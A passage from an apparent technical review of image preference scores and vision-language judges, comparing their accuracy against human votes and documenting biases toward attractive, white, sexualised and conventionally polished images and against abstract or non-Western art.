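Hu and colleagues suggest that preference models did poorly because several were trained on images from the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. Results on older images support this explanation. In *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, Do, Yoon and colleagues tested models on 6,399 pairs from ImageReward's test set. HPSv3 scored 66.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.8% and GPT-4o 57.7%. On 444 pairs of photo edits, which HPSv3 was not trained to judge, it scored 52.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.2%. In *MJ-Bench*, an earlier benchmark, small scoring models also beat open vision-language judges on image quality and match with the text, although GPT-4o did best on average.

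The judges have also improved, so the age of the training data explains only part of the difference. GPT-4o trails HPSv3 by nine points on the older images and matches it on the newer ones. The judges that clearly beat HPSv3 on the newer images were released in 2025.

The judges also benefit from comparing both images at once, whereas a preference model scores each image alone. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage by running the same models both ways on pairs of generated images that people had voted on. The judge Qwen3-VL 8B matched people on 49.1% of text-to-image pairs when it graded images one at a time, and on 60.5% when it compared them. Equal grades probably account for part of the first figure, because a judge that gives both images a 7 has not picked a winner. A version of UnifiedReward built on the same network gained much less, rising from 64.2% to 67.0%.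 Training on preferences seems to provide much of the benefit that a judge without it gets from seeing the images side by side.

Accuracy also depends on whether both images come from the same generator, as they do in 57% of the pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Gemini 3 Pro judged 79.7% of different-generator pairs correctly but only 70.4% of same-generator pairs. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Hu and colleagues give this breakdown only for the best judges, not for preference models. A preference model with 60% accuracy overall and a similar ten-point gap would get about 56% of same-generator pairs right. Same-generator accuracy is the relevant figure for best-of-n selection and training, because both depend on comparing images from one generator.

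The judges' accuracy also depends on the prompts. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* breaks their results down by source, and the lowest accuracies, from 47% to 66%, are on prompts from WISE, a benchmark that tests world knowledge. A judge needs that knowledge to work out what the picture should show and reliably choose the better one.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on their pairs predicts success in best-of-n selection. Seven judges each chose the best of eight candidates through knockout comparisons. The judges' accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the scores of their chosen images on a separate benchmark. With GPT-5 choosing, FLUX's score on that benchmark rose from 73% to 79%. The images were scored with the benchmark's own metric, so the experiment doesn't show how much more people would have liked them.

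### Do judges and people respond to the same attributes?

A vision-language judge may pick the same image as a person for a different reason. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked both AI researchers and vision-language judges to rate pairs of images on six attributes and overall. They published the study in 2026, but the judges date from 2024, so the results describe older models.

PickScore, the best preference model, and GPT-4o, the best judge, tracked people's overall ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.46. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed at 0.41, then HPSv2 and ImageReward at 0.40. Kappa was much lower, at 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for PickScore. Some of the disagreement reflects individual taste, because only one person rated each pair.

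GPT-4o's judgements correlated most closely with people's on whether the requested objects were present (0.50, compared with 0.34 for style). But on these images, that attribute seemed to matter least to people's overall choices.

The overall ratings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed aesthetics, as people's did, but Claude's were also strongly linked to object adherence, while people's had stronger links to style and visual flaws. If a new generator included more of the requested objects but lost the requested style, Claude's rating might go up while people's ratings went down, even if the two had agreed on every earlier generator.

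GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes were nearly unrelated to one another. It may have assessed each attribute separately, as the researchers had asked, whereas people who liked an image overall may have rated it higher on every attribute.

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested the judges on one attribute at a time, using sets of images they built to differ in little else. For anatomy, they rendered human bodies from a 3D model and gave half of them impossible joint positions. People could spot these bodies easily, and the judges did clearly worse than people. The paper is inconsistent about style, which its introduction lists both among the tasks that are easy for the judges and among those that are hard for them.

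The attribute comparisons could not include PickScore and the other preference models, because they produce only one number. Researchers could still test whether that number correlates with people's ratings of style.

### Ranking generators is easier than ranking images

A score that is often wrong about single images can still put generators in the right order. Suppose the better of two generators scores higher on average, but the mean difference between their scores is only 0.1 of the difference's standard deviation across prompts. If the differences follow a bell curve, the better generator gets the higher score on 54% of prompts.

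Averaging over n prompts shrinks the random variation by a factor of √n, so the chance that the better generator has the higher average is

P(right order) = Φ(0.1 × √n)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 100 prompts the chance is 84%, and with 1,000 it is 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that errors on different prompts are independent. Averaging cannot remove a bias that affects all the prompts. If the score overrates the weaker generator's glossy look by 0.2 standard deviations on every prompt, the average will approach a lead of 0.1 for the weaker generator. With a thousand prompts, the score will then rank the two generators in the wrong order 99.9% of the time.

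If the errors on any two prompts have a correlation of only 0.01, the chance of getting the order right with 1,000 prompts falls from 99.9% to about 83%, and adding more prompts cannot raise it above 84%. Developers who report a narrow margin of error on a thousand-prompt average have usually assumed that this correlation is zero.

Published tests also show that the scores match people's rankings of generators better than their choices between individual images. Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators by their average scores on 12,000 prompts and compared the order with people's using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. ImageReward had a correlation of 0.77, although it picked the preferred image in only 58.6% of HPDv3 pairs. PickScore had 0.81, HPSv2 0.87 and HPSv3 0.94, and even the aesthetic predictor had 0.76. CLIP without preference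 training had 0.30.

These correlations are high partly because the generators differed so much. The average HPSv3 score was −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and between 10.26 and 10.55 for the best four generators. Any score that separates the weak generators from the strong ones will get most of the order right. Ranking the best four is harder, and HPSv2 gave three of them the same score.

*GenArena* evaluates vision-language judges on image editing, where the generator receives a picture and an instruction to change it. Li and colleagues used Arena's votes as the human ranking, which is a common choice. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, calls arena rankings the "de facto gold standard" for overall comparison. For seven editing models, the ranking from the judge's pairwise comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with Arena's. The correlation was 0.36 when the ranking came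 from pointwise grades, where the judge sees one result at a time.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to pairwise judging. However, Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons and GPT-4.1 gave the grades, so the change of judge could also explain the difference. There were also only seven models. If they were a random sample of editing models, the 95% interval around 0.86 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.98. The pairwise accuracies are better evidence that comparison helps, because the same judge used both methods.

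The full GenArena ranking covers 14 models and 6,086 prompts, and uses a larger judge that matched people on 68% of single pairs. Its correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that require reasoning, and only 0.50 for pictures that combine several reference images. Yet the judge's accuracy on single pairs of this last kind was 66.3%, almost the same as on basic edits. Li and colleagues suggest that Arena's visitors make simpler requests than the prompts in this part of their test. If so, the correlation is low because the two rankings are based on different tasks, not because the judge is at fault.

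After analysing more than 4 million text-to-image prompts, Arena concluded that a single overall ranking of generators was no longer enough, and added rankings for separate categories. A preference score could therefore match the overall ranking but still be wrong about which generator is best at illustration.

### AutoEval: a score in place of votes

In July 2026, Arena described AutoEval, a system that gives a new model a provisional place on its leaderboards before enough people have voted. AutoEval takes real prompts and existing responses from the live site, has the new model respond to the same prompts, and scores both responses with a preference model. It turns each difference in score into a probability, counts that as a fraction of a vote, and combines these votes with people's votes on the other models. A ranking takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result as AutoEval and updates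 it as human votes arrive.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a preference model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The correlation between AutoEval's ranking and the ranking from live votes exceeded 0.98. This is a stronger test than holding back a random share of old votes, because the training votes included none of the models being ranked. But the figure, which Arena reports before discussing images, isn't a result for image generators.

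Arena trained a text-to-image preference model on over 3 million pairs and tested it on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Arena reports that the model scored more than 9 points higher than the next-best scorer that grades images one at a time, among those tested, which included HPSv3, UnifiedReward and PickScore. It gives no absolute accuracy. If the runner-up was HPSv3 with the 60.2% that Hu and colleagues measured, the Arena model got a little over 69%, close to GPT-5 and still below Gemini 3 Pro. That would be a large improvement for a preference model on recent images, but the test doesn't directly measure how well the model ranks generators.

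AutoEval's accuracy also depends on how close two models' ratings are. In comparisons between pairs drawn from more than 40 models, it chose the better model over 90% of the time when their true ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. In the text-to-image ranking that Arena (2026) published on 5 June, seven of the eleven gaps between neighbours in the top twelve were under 10 points. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4% of votes, so ranking two such neighbours in the wrong order is a small error for someone choosing a generator, but it may matter more to a company that wants to advertise first place.

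The agreement might not hold if developers trained their generators against a similar score. Arena's test covers the models that appeared after April, and Arena does not describe any of them as trained against its preference model. On ordinary models, many of the score's errors may be unrelated to which model is better, so they largely cancel out in the average. Training a generator to raise a similar score also rewards whatever that score overrates, so the same error can appear on prompt after prompt. As in the earlier example, averaging would not remove it. AutoEval could then rank that generator too high while still accurately ranking every competitor that had not been trained this way.

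A developer could cause this problem without Arena's own model, because a preference model trained on similar votes could make many of the same errors. Arena has some protection because people's votes eventually correct the provisional rating. Arena could test for the problem by training several generators against a separate preference model and comparing their AutoEval ratings with blind votes. A high correlation for these generators would be much better evidence that AutoEval is safe to use as a target than the 0.98 correlation is.

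### When the scores of strong generators bunch together

As generators improve, their images may all receive similar scores. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, September 2026) applied PickScore to 307,772 images from four strong open generators, Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage. Each generator's average was between 0.887 and 0.907 on a rescaled range (raw PickScore values are near 20). The standard deviation was less than 5% of the average.

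For comparison, Yu and Lu scored the same images with GenEval 2, which checks each object, count, attribute and spatial relation in the prompt. The generators' average scores ranged from 0.734 to 0.829, with standard deviations between 18% and 23% of the average. Yu and Lu conclude that preference scores have become nearly useless for training strong generators because they barely distinguish one image from another.

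Low spread alone does not prove this. The ratio of the standard deviation to the average makes sense only if zero has a fixed meaning, and adding a constant to every PickScore changes none of its predictions. Here the standard deviation is about 0.04 and the average is about 0.9. Subtracting 0.8 from every score would raise the ratio from under 5% to about 40% without changing any image's rank.

A narrow range of scores need not weaken training either. The common method that Yu and Lu describe scores a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Shrinking every difference in the group tenfold would leave the result almost the same, unless the differences became so small that rounding, or the tiny constant added to prevent division by zero, began to matter. But the division also magnifies noise, so if the images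 in a group are equally good, small accidental differences in score will become strong training signals.

The important question is whether small differences between scores still match people's choices. Small differences may be correct, because if two images are almost equally good, votes will split nearly evenly and a well-calibrated model should give them similar scores.

Yu and Lu also compared how PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked images made from the same prompt. The two agreed on 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, which is only slightly better than chance. PickScore is therefore a poor guide to whether these images contain what the prompt asked for. But GenEval 2 measures only that, and the comparison used no human votes. If two images both show the requested three pink cows, a person may still prefer one for its light or composition.

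*Multimodal RewardBench 2* has human votes on images from recent generators, and PickScore got 58.6% of those pairs right. That is well below what the annotators' agreement would allow, but better than guessing, even with the easiest pairs removed. PickScore can therefore still distinguish between good images to some extent, and the evidence for its weakness comes from these votes, not from the narrow range of its scores. To find out how well it distinguishes between images from a single strong generator, researchers would need many pairs of that generator's images, with the same prompt for both images and several votes on each pair. They could then compare PickScore's accuracy with the highest accuracy that the annotators' agreement on those pairs would allow.

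## Which images do the scores systematically misjudge?

In about 41% of the pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, PickScore gave the higher score to the image that people rejected, but a developer can't tell from that figure which kinds of image cause the errors. Errors that always favour the same kind of image matter most, because averaging over many prompts does not remove them.

Researchers audit the scores for systematic errors by taking pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the expression on a face, and scoring both images with the same prompt. If the score moves in the same direction across many pairs, it depends on that attribute. But no editing tool changes exactly one thing, so every audit leaves some doubt about what changed the score.

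An audit also needs a rule for how the score should behave. Mannering and colleagues' rule for faces is that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt specifies it. Similar rules make sense for brightness, sharpness and mood.

A score can break such a rule for two reasons. It may disagree with its raters, scoring one image higher when people would choose the other. Or it may reproduce their bias, because the raters favoured attractive faces and the network learned to predict their votes. More votes of the same kind can correct a disagreement, but they make the score reproduce a bias more exactly. To find out which has happened, researchers have to show people the same pairs they gave the score, and few audits do this.

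### Rich detail

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scores built on CLIP or BLIP are lower for images that show more than the prompt mentions. A prompt for a cat on a chair leaves out the wallpaper, the light and the weave of the cushion. An image that shows all of these contains a lot of information that the text lacks, which they say lowers the measured match between the two.

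The argument splits the information in an image v into two parts:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

Here I(v;t) is the information that the image shares with the text t, and I(v|t) is everything else in the image. Ba and colleagues then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP(v,t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

where I(t) is the information in the text. Suppose the text contains 10 units. A plain image that shares 8 of them and has 8 units of its own scores 8/√(10 × 16), or 0.63. A richer image that shares 9 units and has 31 of its own scores 9/√(10 × 40), or 0.45, even though it covers more of the text.

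This is closer to an analogy than a proof. The real CLIP score depends on an angle, and nothing guarantees that the angle widens as an image gains detail. The paper also says that CLIP's training leads the network to discard most image information that doesn't help it match images with text. If that is right, much of the wallpaper doesn't affect the score.

The team tested the idea on 800 short prompts. Language models expanded each prompt with descriptions of style and detail, and six generators made images from both versions. For all six generators, images from the expanded prompts had lower average CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore scores than images from the short prompts. They had higher scores on the LAION aesthetic predictor, which does not take the prompt as input.

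Most of the drops were small. PickScore's average fell by 0.29 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a gap that would give the plainer image 57% of the votes under the Bradley–Terry formula. It fell by only 0.02 for a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which would give the plainer image 50.5%. The oldest generator had one of the largest drops on nearly every score, although the proposed mechanism should hurt strong generators most, because they add the most detail. A simpler explanation is that a weak generator follows the original request less closely when the prompt gets longer.

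Nobody voted on these pairs either, so the study doesn't show whether people would have preferred the richer images. The expansion could add phrases such as "cinematic post-processing", which change the style as well as the detail. A language model removed additions that clashed with the original prompt, and experts who checked 1,000 items from a related dataset found that 95% of the images met the requirements. But someone who asked for a plain drawing and got a cinematic one would probably also give it a lower score.

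The alternative that Ba and colleagues propose is the image-contained-text score, or ICT. It measures how much of the text an image covers and stops rising once the image covers enough. The training target for an ordinary image is

target = min(CLIP(v,t) / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold. If θ were 0.30, CLIP scores of 0.24 and 0.36 would become 0.8 and 1, and any further similarity would earn nothing. The team then trained CLIP on sets of three images. Two came from a Pick-a-Pic pair, one chosen and one rejected by the voter, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made the third from an expanded version of the prompt. The third image always had a target of 1. A second network, HP, scores the image without the prompt and learns to put the third image above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. The combined score is the product of the two.

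On test images, the combined score ranked the third image above the chosen one every time, while PickScore did so in 75% of cases. But Ba and colleagues assumed the third image was better without any votes to show it. All the third images also came from one recent generator and the others from older ones, so a network could reach 100% by learning what that generator's images look like. On the pairs with real votes, the combined score matched the voters' choice 66.4% of the time and PickScore 74.8%. The reported gain of almost ten points over PickScore is an average that includes the assumed answers. PickScore's 75% also weakens the original complaint, since it usually scored the detailed modern image higher.

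The strongest evidence for the new scores comes from a study in which ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was trained with HP, they preferred its images to the original model's in 70.9% of comparisons, compared with 67.3% for the combined score and 56.2% for ICT alone. They also preferred the combined score's images to those from training with PickScore 71.4% of the time. The largest gain over the original model came from HP, which ignores the prompt, so a better measure of how well images match the text explains only part of the improvement.

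Training with ICT raised the generator's result on GenEval, which tests whether images match the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, from 0.69 to 0.71. Training with PickScore lowered it to 0.66, mainly because of errors in colour. These results support ICT as a training target, but they don't show whether older scores differ from human votes when one generator produces both a plain image and a detailed one.

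### Deliberately unpretty styles

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when a user asks for qualities most people dislike, such as murky light, clashing colours or a blurred subject. They started with 300 ordinary photo captions and 12 aesthetic qualities for which another research team had written rating guidelines. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four of the qualities those guidelines describe as bad.

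Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. The team scored both images against the rewritten prompt, so the image that matched it should have received the higher score. When one prompt asked for a noisy image with poor lighting and little background detail, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image that matched and 11.56 to the clean image made from the original caption.

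| Score | Share of pairs in which the image that fits the prompt scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96.5 |
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| MPS | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 |

HPSv3 is the most accurate of these scores on ordinary votes, but it does worse than chance here. Apart from PickScore, the ranking is the reverse of that on the HPDv3 test set, where HPSv3 came first and CLIP last. The results for BLIP and CLIP also show that small networks can process such prompts. ImageReward started from BLIP and was right 20 percentage points less often than BLIP, so its preference training probably caused much of the drop.

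The correct answers came from the same Qwen vision-language model that wrote the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared its judgements with human ratings and found high agreement (weighted kappa 0.80). GPT-5, used as a second judge, agreed with Qwen on 85.3% of pairs, so PickScore's 85.1% is about as good as the result of a much larger general model.

The other reported figures imply that the unpolished image was the correct answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. A score with a crude bias against polished images would therefore also have done well, so the high results for BLIP and CLIP may overstate how well they judge whether an image matches its prompt. This imbalance casts less doubt on HPSv3's low result, which means that it usually scored the polished image higher even though the prompt had asked for the other one.

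In a more controlled version of the experiment, Nano Banana, an image model from Google, generated happy images and then edited them to show anger, fear or sadness while keeping everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching image higher in only 19% of the anger pairs, 32% of the fear pairs and 44% of the sadness pairs. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%, and HPSv2 in between 64% and 88%.

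Generators may fail to make deliberately ugly images, so Guo and colleagues used real photographs. They took 2,928 from a collection of work posted on photography sites, selected for intentional effects such as grain, blur or extreme exposure. A model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that mentioned the effect and one that described only the content. A generator made a clean image from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that mentioned the effect. The clean image scored 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the caption asked for the look of degraded film.

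Under the basic Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.90 implies a 99.7% chance that people would choose the clean image, although HPSv3 also uses a spread for each image, which would lower the figure. The two pictures differ in more than the effect, since one is a photograph and the other is generated, and they also differ in composition and often in their subjects' appearance. The emotion edits isolate the attribute better, but the photographs show that the problem is not limited to generated pictures.

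Paintings provide weaker evidence of misjudgement. About 10,000 of them averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would place them tenth among the 12 entries on its August 2025 leaderboard, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. But the paintings' captions differ from the leaderboard's prompts, so the scores are not strictly comparable. A fair test would have HPSv3 score a painting and a glossy alternative for the same caption.

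The team also looked at generators already trained for general appeal. One of these, DanceFlux, is a version of FLUX trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, its image for the unpretty prompt fitted that prompt no better than its image for the original caption. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how clearly a face showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness, up from 0.50 for the version of FLUX it started from, and 0.27 for anger, down from 0.51.

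A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with PickScore made prettier images than the original model but followed prompts for unpretty images about as often. This fits PickScore's better result in the table and suggests that the choice of score affects how much control a user loses.

### Faces

In Guo's tests, the angry faces and grainy photographs match their prompts, so scoring them lower is an error if matching the prompt takes priority. A prompt that asks only for a photo of a face is a harder case, because it gives no reason to prefer one real face over another. Mannering and colleagues used images of this kind to test whether the bias starts with the people who vote.

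The study recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 47 of them. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", and then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should differ little in technical quality.

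Participants tended to give a higher rank to the real face they found more attractive. This bias appeared both when they were asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when they were asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006), and it was larger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face first may have made it look better to them.

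The team then simulated a voting leaderboard with two entrants. One entrant had the less attractive real photographs (average rating 34), and the other had the more attractive generated faces (average rating 68). The participants' rankings decided each match. Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces led by an average of about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 67% of votes. When the team reversed the selection, the real photographs were 10 rating points more attractive and led by only 12 Elo points.

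This gap illustrates the upper end of the effect, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose images that were far apart in attractiveness. The generated faces were also good enough that being real gave the photographs little advantage. Attractiveness would probably matter less if one entrant's faces had obvious flaws. A real leaderboard also covers more than faces. If one generator won 67% of the votes on portraits and tied on everything else, and portraits made up a tenth of the votes, it would lead by about 12 rating points overall. That is still as large as many gaps between neighbours near the top of Arena's ranking.

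To see whether preference models have the same bias, the team edited 100 face photographs with software that strengthens or weakens one labelled attribute at a time. They edited each photograph four times for each of 40 attributes, including blond hair, glasses and "attractive", which produced 16,000 images. Every image had the caption "a photo of a face". The team then measured the correlation between edit strength and score.

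Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30) and outside the top five for CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Since PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 started from CLIP, the bias probably came from the preference votes. More specific captions from a language model weakened the correlation for most scores and removed it for ImageReward, whose rater instructions put the least weight on personal taste.

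Making a face more "attractive" with this software may also change its age, its skin or the quality of the image. The team therefore also scored real, unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of these preference models trained partly on real images. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in each of two datasets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. That is much less than the edits might suggest, but attractiveness was still the best single predictor among the 40 attributes.

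In their last experiment, Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a score, with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On the generator PixArt-α, the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 in 20 steps. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so images that had matched the prompt no longer did. On SDXL-Turbo, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

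The attractiveness figures come from another network, which matched human labels 81% of the time in a validation set, so individual values are rough. But a change from 0.15 to 0.87 over 5,000 images is too large to be explained by the network's errors. In a smaller run with 50 steps, attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face. Apparent gender changed from male to female in 61 faces and from female to male in three, and nearly all changes in apparent age made the face younger.

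Training the generator itself had a similar effect. Attractiveness rose when the team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and when they trained a small face generator with PickScore. The small generator's faces also became younger and more feminine, and many that had not looked white before training looked white afterwards.

People favour attractive faces when asked about image quality, and so do scores trained on people's votes, which suggests that the scores copied the bias. The optimised images are weaker evidence about the raters, because nobody has asked the raters whether they would accept a beautiful face when the prompt asked for an unattractive one.

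#### Correcting the scores

A developer who can't collect new votes can still adjust the scores. Mannering and colleagues propose adding a term that depends on predicted attractiveness:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score, A is the attractiveness of the face, and Ŝ is the corrected score. If β₀ is negative, attractive faces lose points. A small calibration procedure chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise

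loss = (S − Ŝ)² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one does not help predict the other. The constant λ sets how much the scores may change to reduce this mutual information.

The team generated 10,000 face images with each of five generators, from prompts that did not mention attractiveness. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images per generator and tested it on the rest. The correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. Across four scores and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction, and none exceeded 0.11 afterward.

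The correction takes little compute and leaves the scores only weakly correlated with attractiveness, but that does not by itself make them better at measuring quality. A face with misshapen eyes is both less attractive and technically worse, so removing everything that correlates with attractiveness may also remove some of the penalty for malformed faces. The team did not compare the corrected scores with human judgements of fidelity. The correction also has to be switched off when the prompt is for an attractive face, and any bias in the network that predicts attractiveness carries over into the corrected scores.

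### Race, gender and sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test how scores respond to race and gender when the prompt specifies neither. They began with prompts such as "photo of a doctor" and searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman. They then raised the score without adding race or gender to the prompt. The face's apparent race should have stayed the same, because changing it could not improve the match with the prompt.

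According to the team's classifier, 89.2% of the images that did not start with a white subject ended with one under HPSv2, compared with 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. The vast majority of images that started with a white subject kept one. Under ImageReward, more than 39% of female subjects also became male, the opposite of what Mannering's team found with HPSv2.1 and prompts about faces. The direction of gender drift therefore seems to depend on the score and the prompt, and prompts about occupations may shift it towards men.

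The search for starting noise may explain some of the change in the subjects' apparent race. If a generator makes white doctors by default, it takes unusual noise to produce anyone else, and almost any further adjustment might push the image back towards the default. Two results suggest this isn't the full explanation. Raising the CLIP score caused far less change than raising the HPSv2 score, and subjects kept their apparent race more often when the team lowered the scores instead of raising them.

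The team also scored existing sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally gave their highest scores to white subjects and their lowest to Asian ones, even with unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so the scores did not simply link white faces with good qualities. VQAScore did show that link, ranking white subjects highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. It uses no preference votes, so its bias must come from elsewhere, probably the training data of the underlying vision-language model.

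When a prompt named an occupation, the gap between the scores of male and female faces followed US employment figures, with faces of the sex that holds most of the jobs tending to score higher. However, male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs that women mostly hold, while the reverse did not occur.

The results on sexualised images are the most troubling. The team used prompts such as a full-body photo of a woman eating a pizza, and classified the images before and after optimisation. Optimising for PickScore raised the share that the classifier marked as at least mildly sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples the clothes disappeared during optimisation, although the prompt had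 not asked for this.

The team acknowledges limits to these measurements. Race is not a visual attribute, and the classifier only finds which group of portraits in a reference database an image most resembles. Matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and filters for sexual content may flag women more readily. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to produce such a large change within the same image by chance.

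It is unclear whether PickScore learned to favour sexualised images of women from its voters. Some of the people who voted on Pick-a-Pic may have preferred such images, but optimisation also produces images unlike any they compared. ReNO finds the changes that raise a score most easily; it does not measure how often the score misranks ordinary pictures. A direct test would show new voters clothed and less clothed versions of the same ordinary scene and compare their choices with PickScore's.

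### The LAION predictor and art

An aesthetic score can also affect a generator's images through the choice of training data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), Taylor, Agnew and colleagues examined the LAION aesthetic predictor, which helped select the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They analysed about 1.2 billion captioned images that had passed its lowest threshold, 4.5, to see which also reached 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" images.

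Captions that mentioned women appeared among the top-scoring images more often than chance would predict, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. In the top group, "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "gay" or "gays" in 102, "transgender" in nine, and "non-binary" in none. The comparison did not match images on other features, so the pictures may differ in many other ways. Filtering a dataset at 6.5 still removes the lower-scoring images, whatever the reason for their scores.

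Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. The results by style matter for any generator meant to imitate more than one tradition.

| Style | Median score | Works scored | Share at 6.5 or above (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 13,060 | 4.9 |
| Realism | 5.87 | 10,733 | 5.9 |
| Romanticism | 5.87 | 7,019 | 5.3 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 2,235 | 0.5 |
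| Pop Art | 5.05 | 1,483 | 0.1 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 2,782 | 0 |

Scores differed even more between individual artists. Of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who is known for Paris street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of 479 by Dalí. Filtering training images at 6.5 would leave a generator almost no Picassos to learn from.

Among 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 97% of those scoring at least 6 came from five of the museum's 19 departments: Asian art, photographs, European paintings, drawings and prints, and the American wing. No object from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian or Greek and Roman art reached 6.5. Part of this gap arises because many of those departments hold pots, tools and statues, which museums photograph for their records rather than to make beautiful pictures. The WikiArt comparison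 avoids this problem because it mostly compares paintings with paintings.

According to public records of how LAION built the predictor, the ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, which may explain the pattern. These raters may well have given realistic landscapes high marks and abstract paintings low ones. If so, the predictor reproduced their taste accurately, and the harm would come from calling that taste "quality" and using it to decide which art a generator is trained on.

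### Should a popular score follow popular taste?

A developer could accept most of these findings and see nothing wrong, because a preference score is meant to predict what people choose. If most people choose the attractive face and the sharp photograph, a score that favours them is correct, and a company that wants to please most of its users has good reason to follow it. Guo and colleagues partly agree, saying that the scores they tested do what their developers trained them to do and that the low marks for unpretty images are not a technical failure.

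The argument is reasonable when a prompt leaves a choice open. Someone who types "a photo of a face" hasn't said whether it should be beautiful, so the majority's taste is a fair guess at what they would like. The argument is less convincing when developers present the result as a measure of image quality, because the 47 participants favoured attractive faces even when asked about fidelity. It is also a poor defence of changing a doctor's race, since a user who already had a good picture of a doctor did not ask for a different person.

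The votes may also represent fewer people than the word "popular" suggests. Guo and colleagues note that about 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. People who like unconventional pictures would have had more trouble passing the entry test for raters. Training used only near-unanimous pairs, so pairs on which these people disagreed with the other raters would have been dropped.

Prompts that ask for something people don't usually prefer are a harder test of the argument. General taste in faces is a poor guide to what people would choose after asking for an unattractive one. Here the evidence favours scores that give more weight to the prompt. PickScore, which was trained on the choices of people who had written their own prompts, scored the fitting image higher in 85% of Guo's pairs. HPSv3 did so in 38%. Its raters judged images made from other people's prompts and were told not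 to rely only on how well the image matched the prompt. The two scores also differ in their networks and training images, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. PickScore's result still shows that a score trained on popular votes can favour images that fit an unusual request most of the time.

A developer can keep attractive defaults and still serve people with unusual requests. Nano Banana made conventional images from the ordinary captions, and its images for the unpretty prompts scored 9.35 points lower on HPSv3 when the team judged both against the original caption. This was the largest drop among the ten generators; DanceFlux's was 1.1 points. A large drop is good here because it means the image changed when the prompt did.

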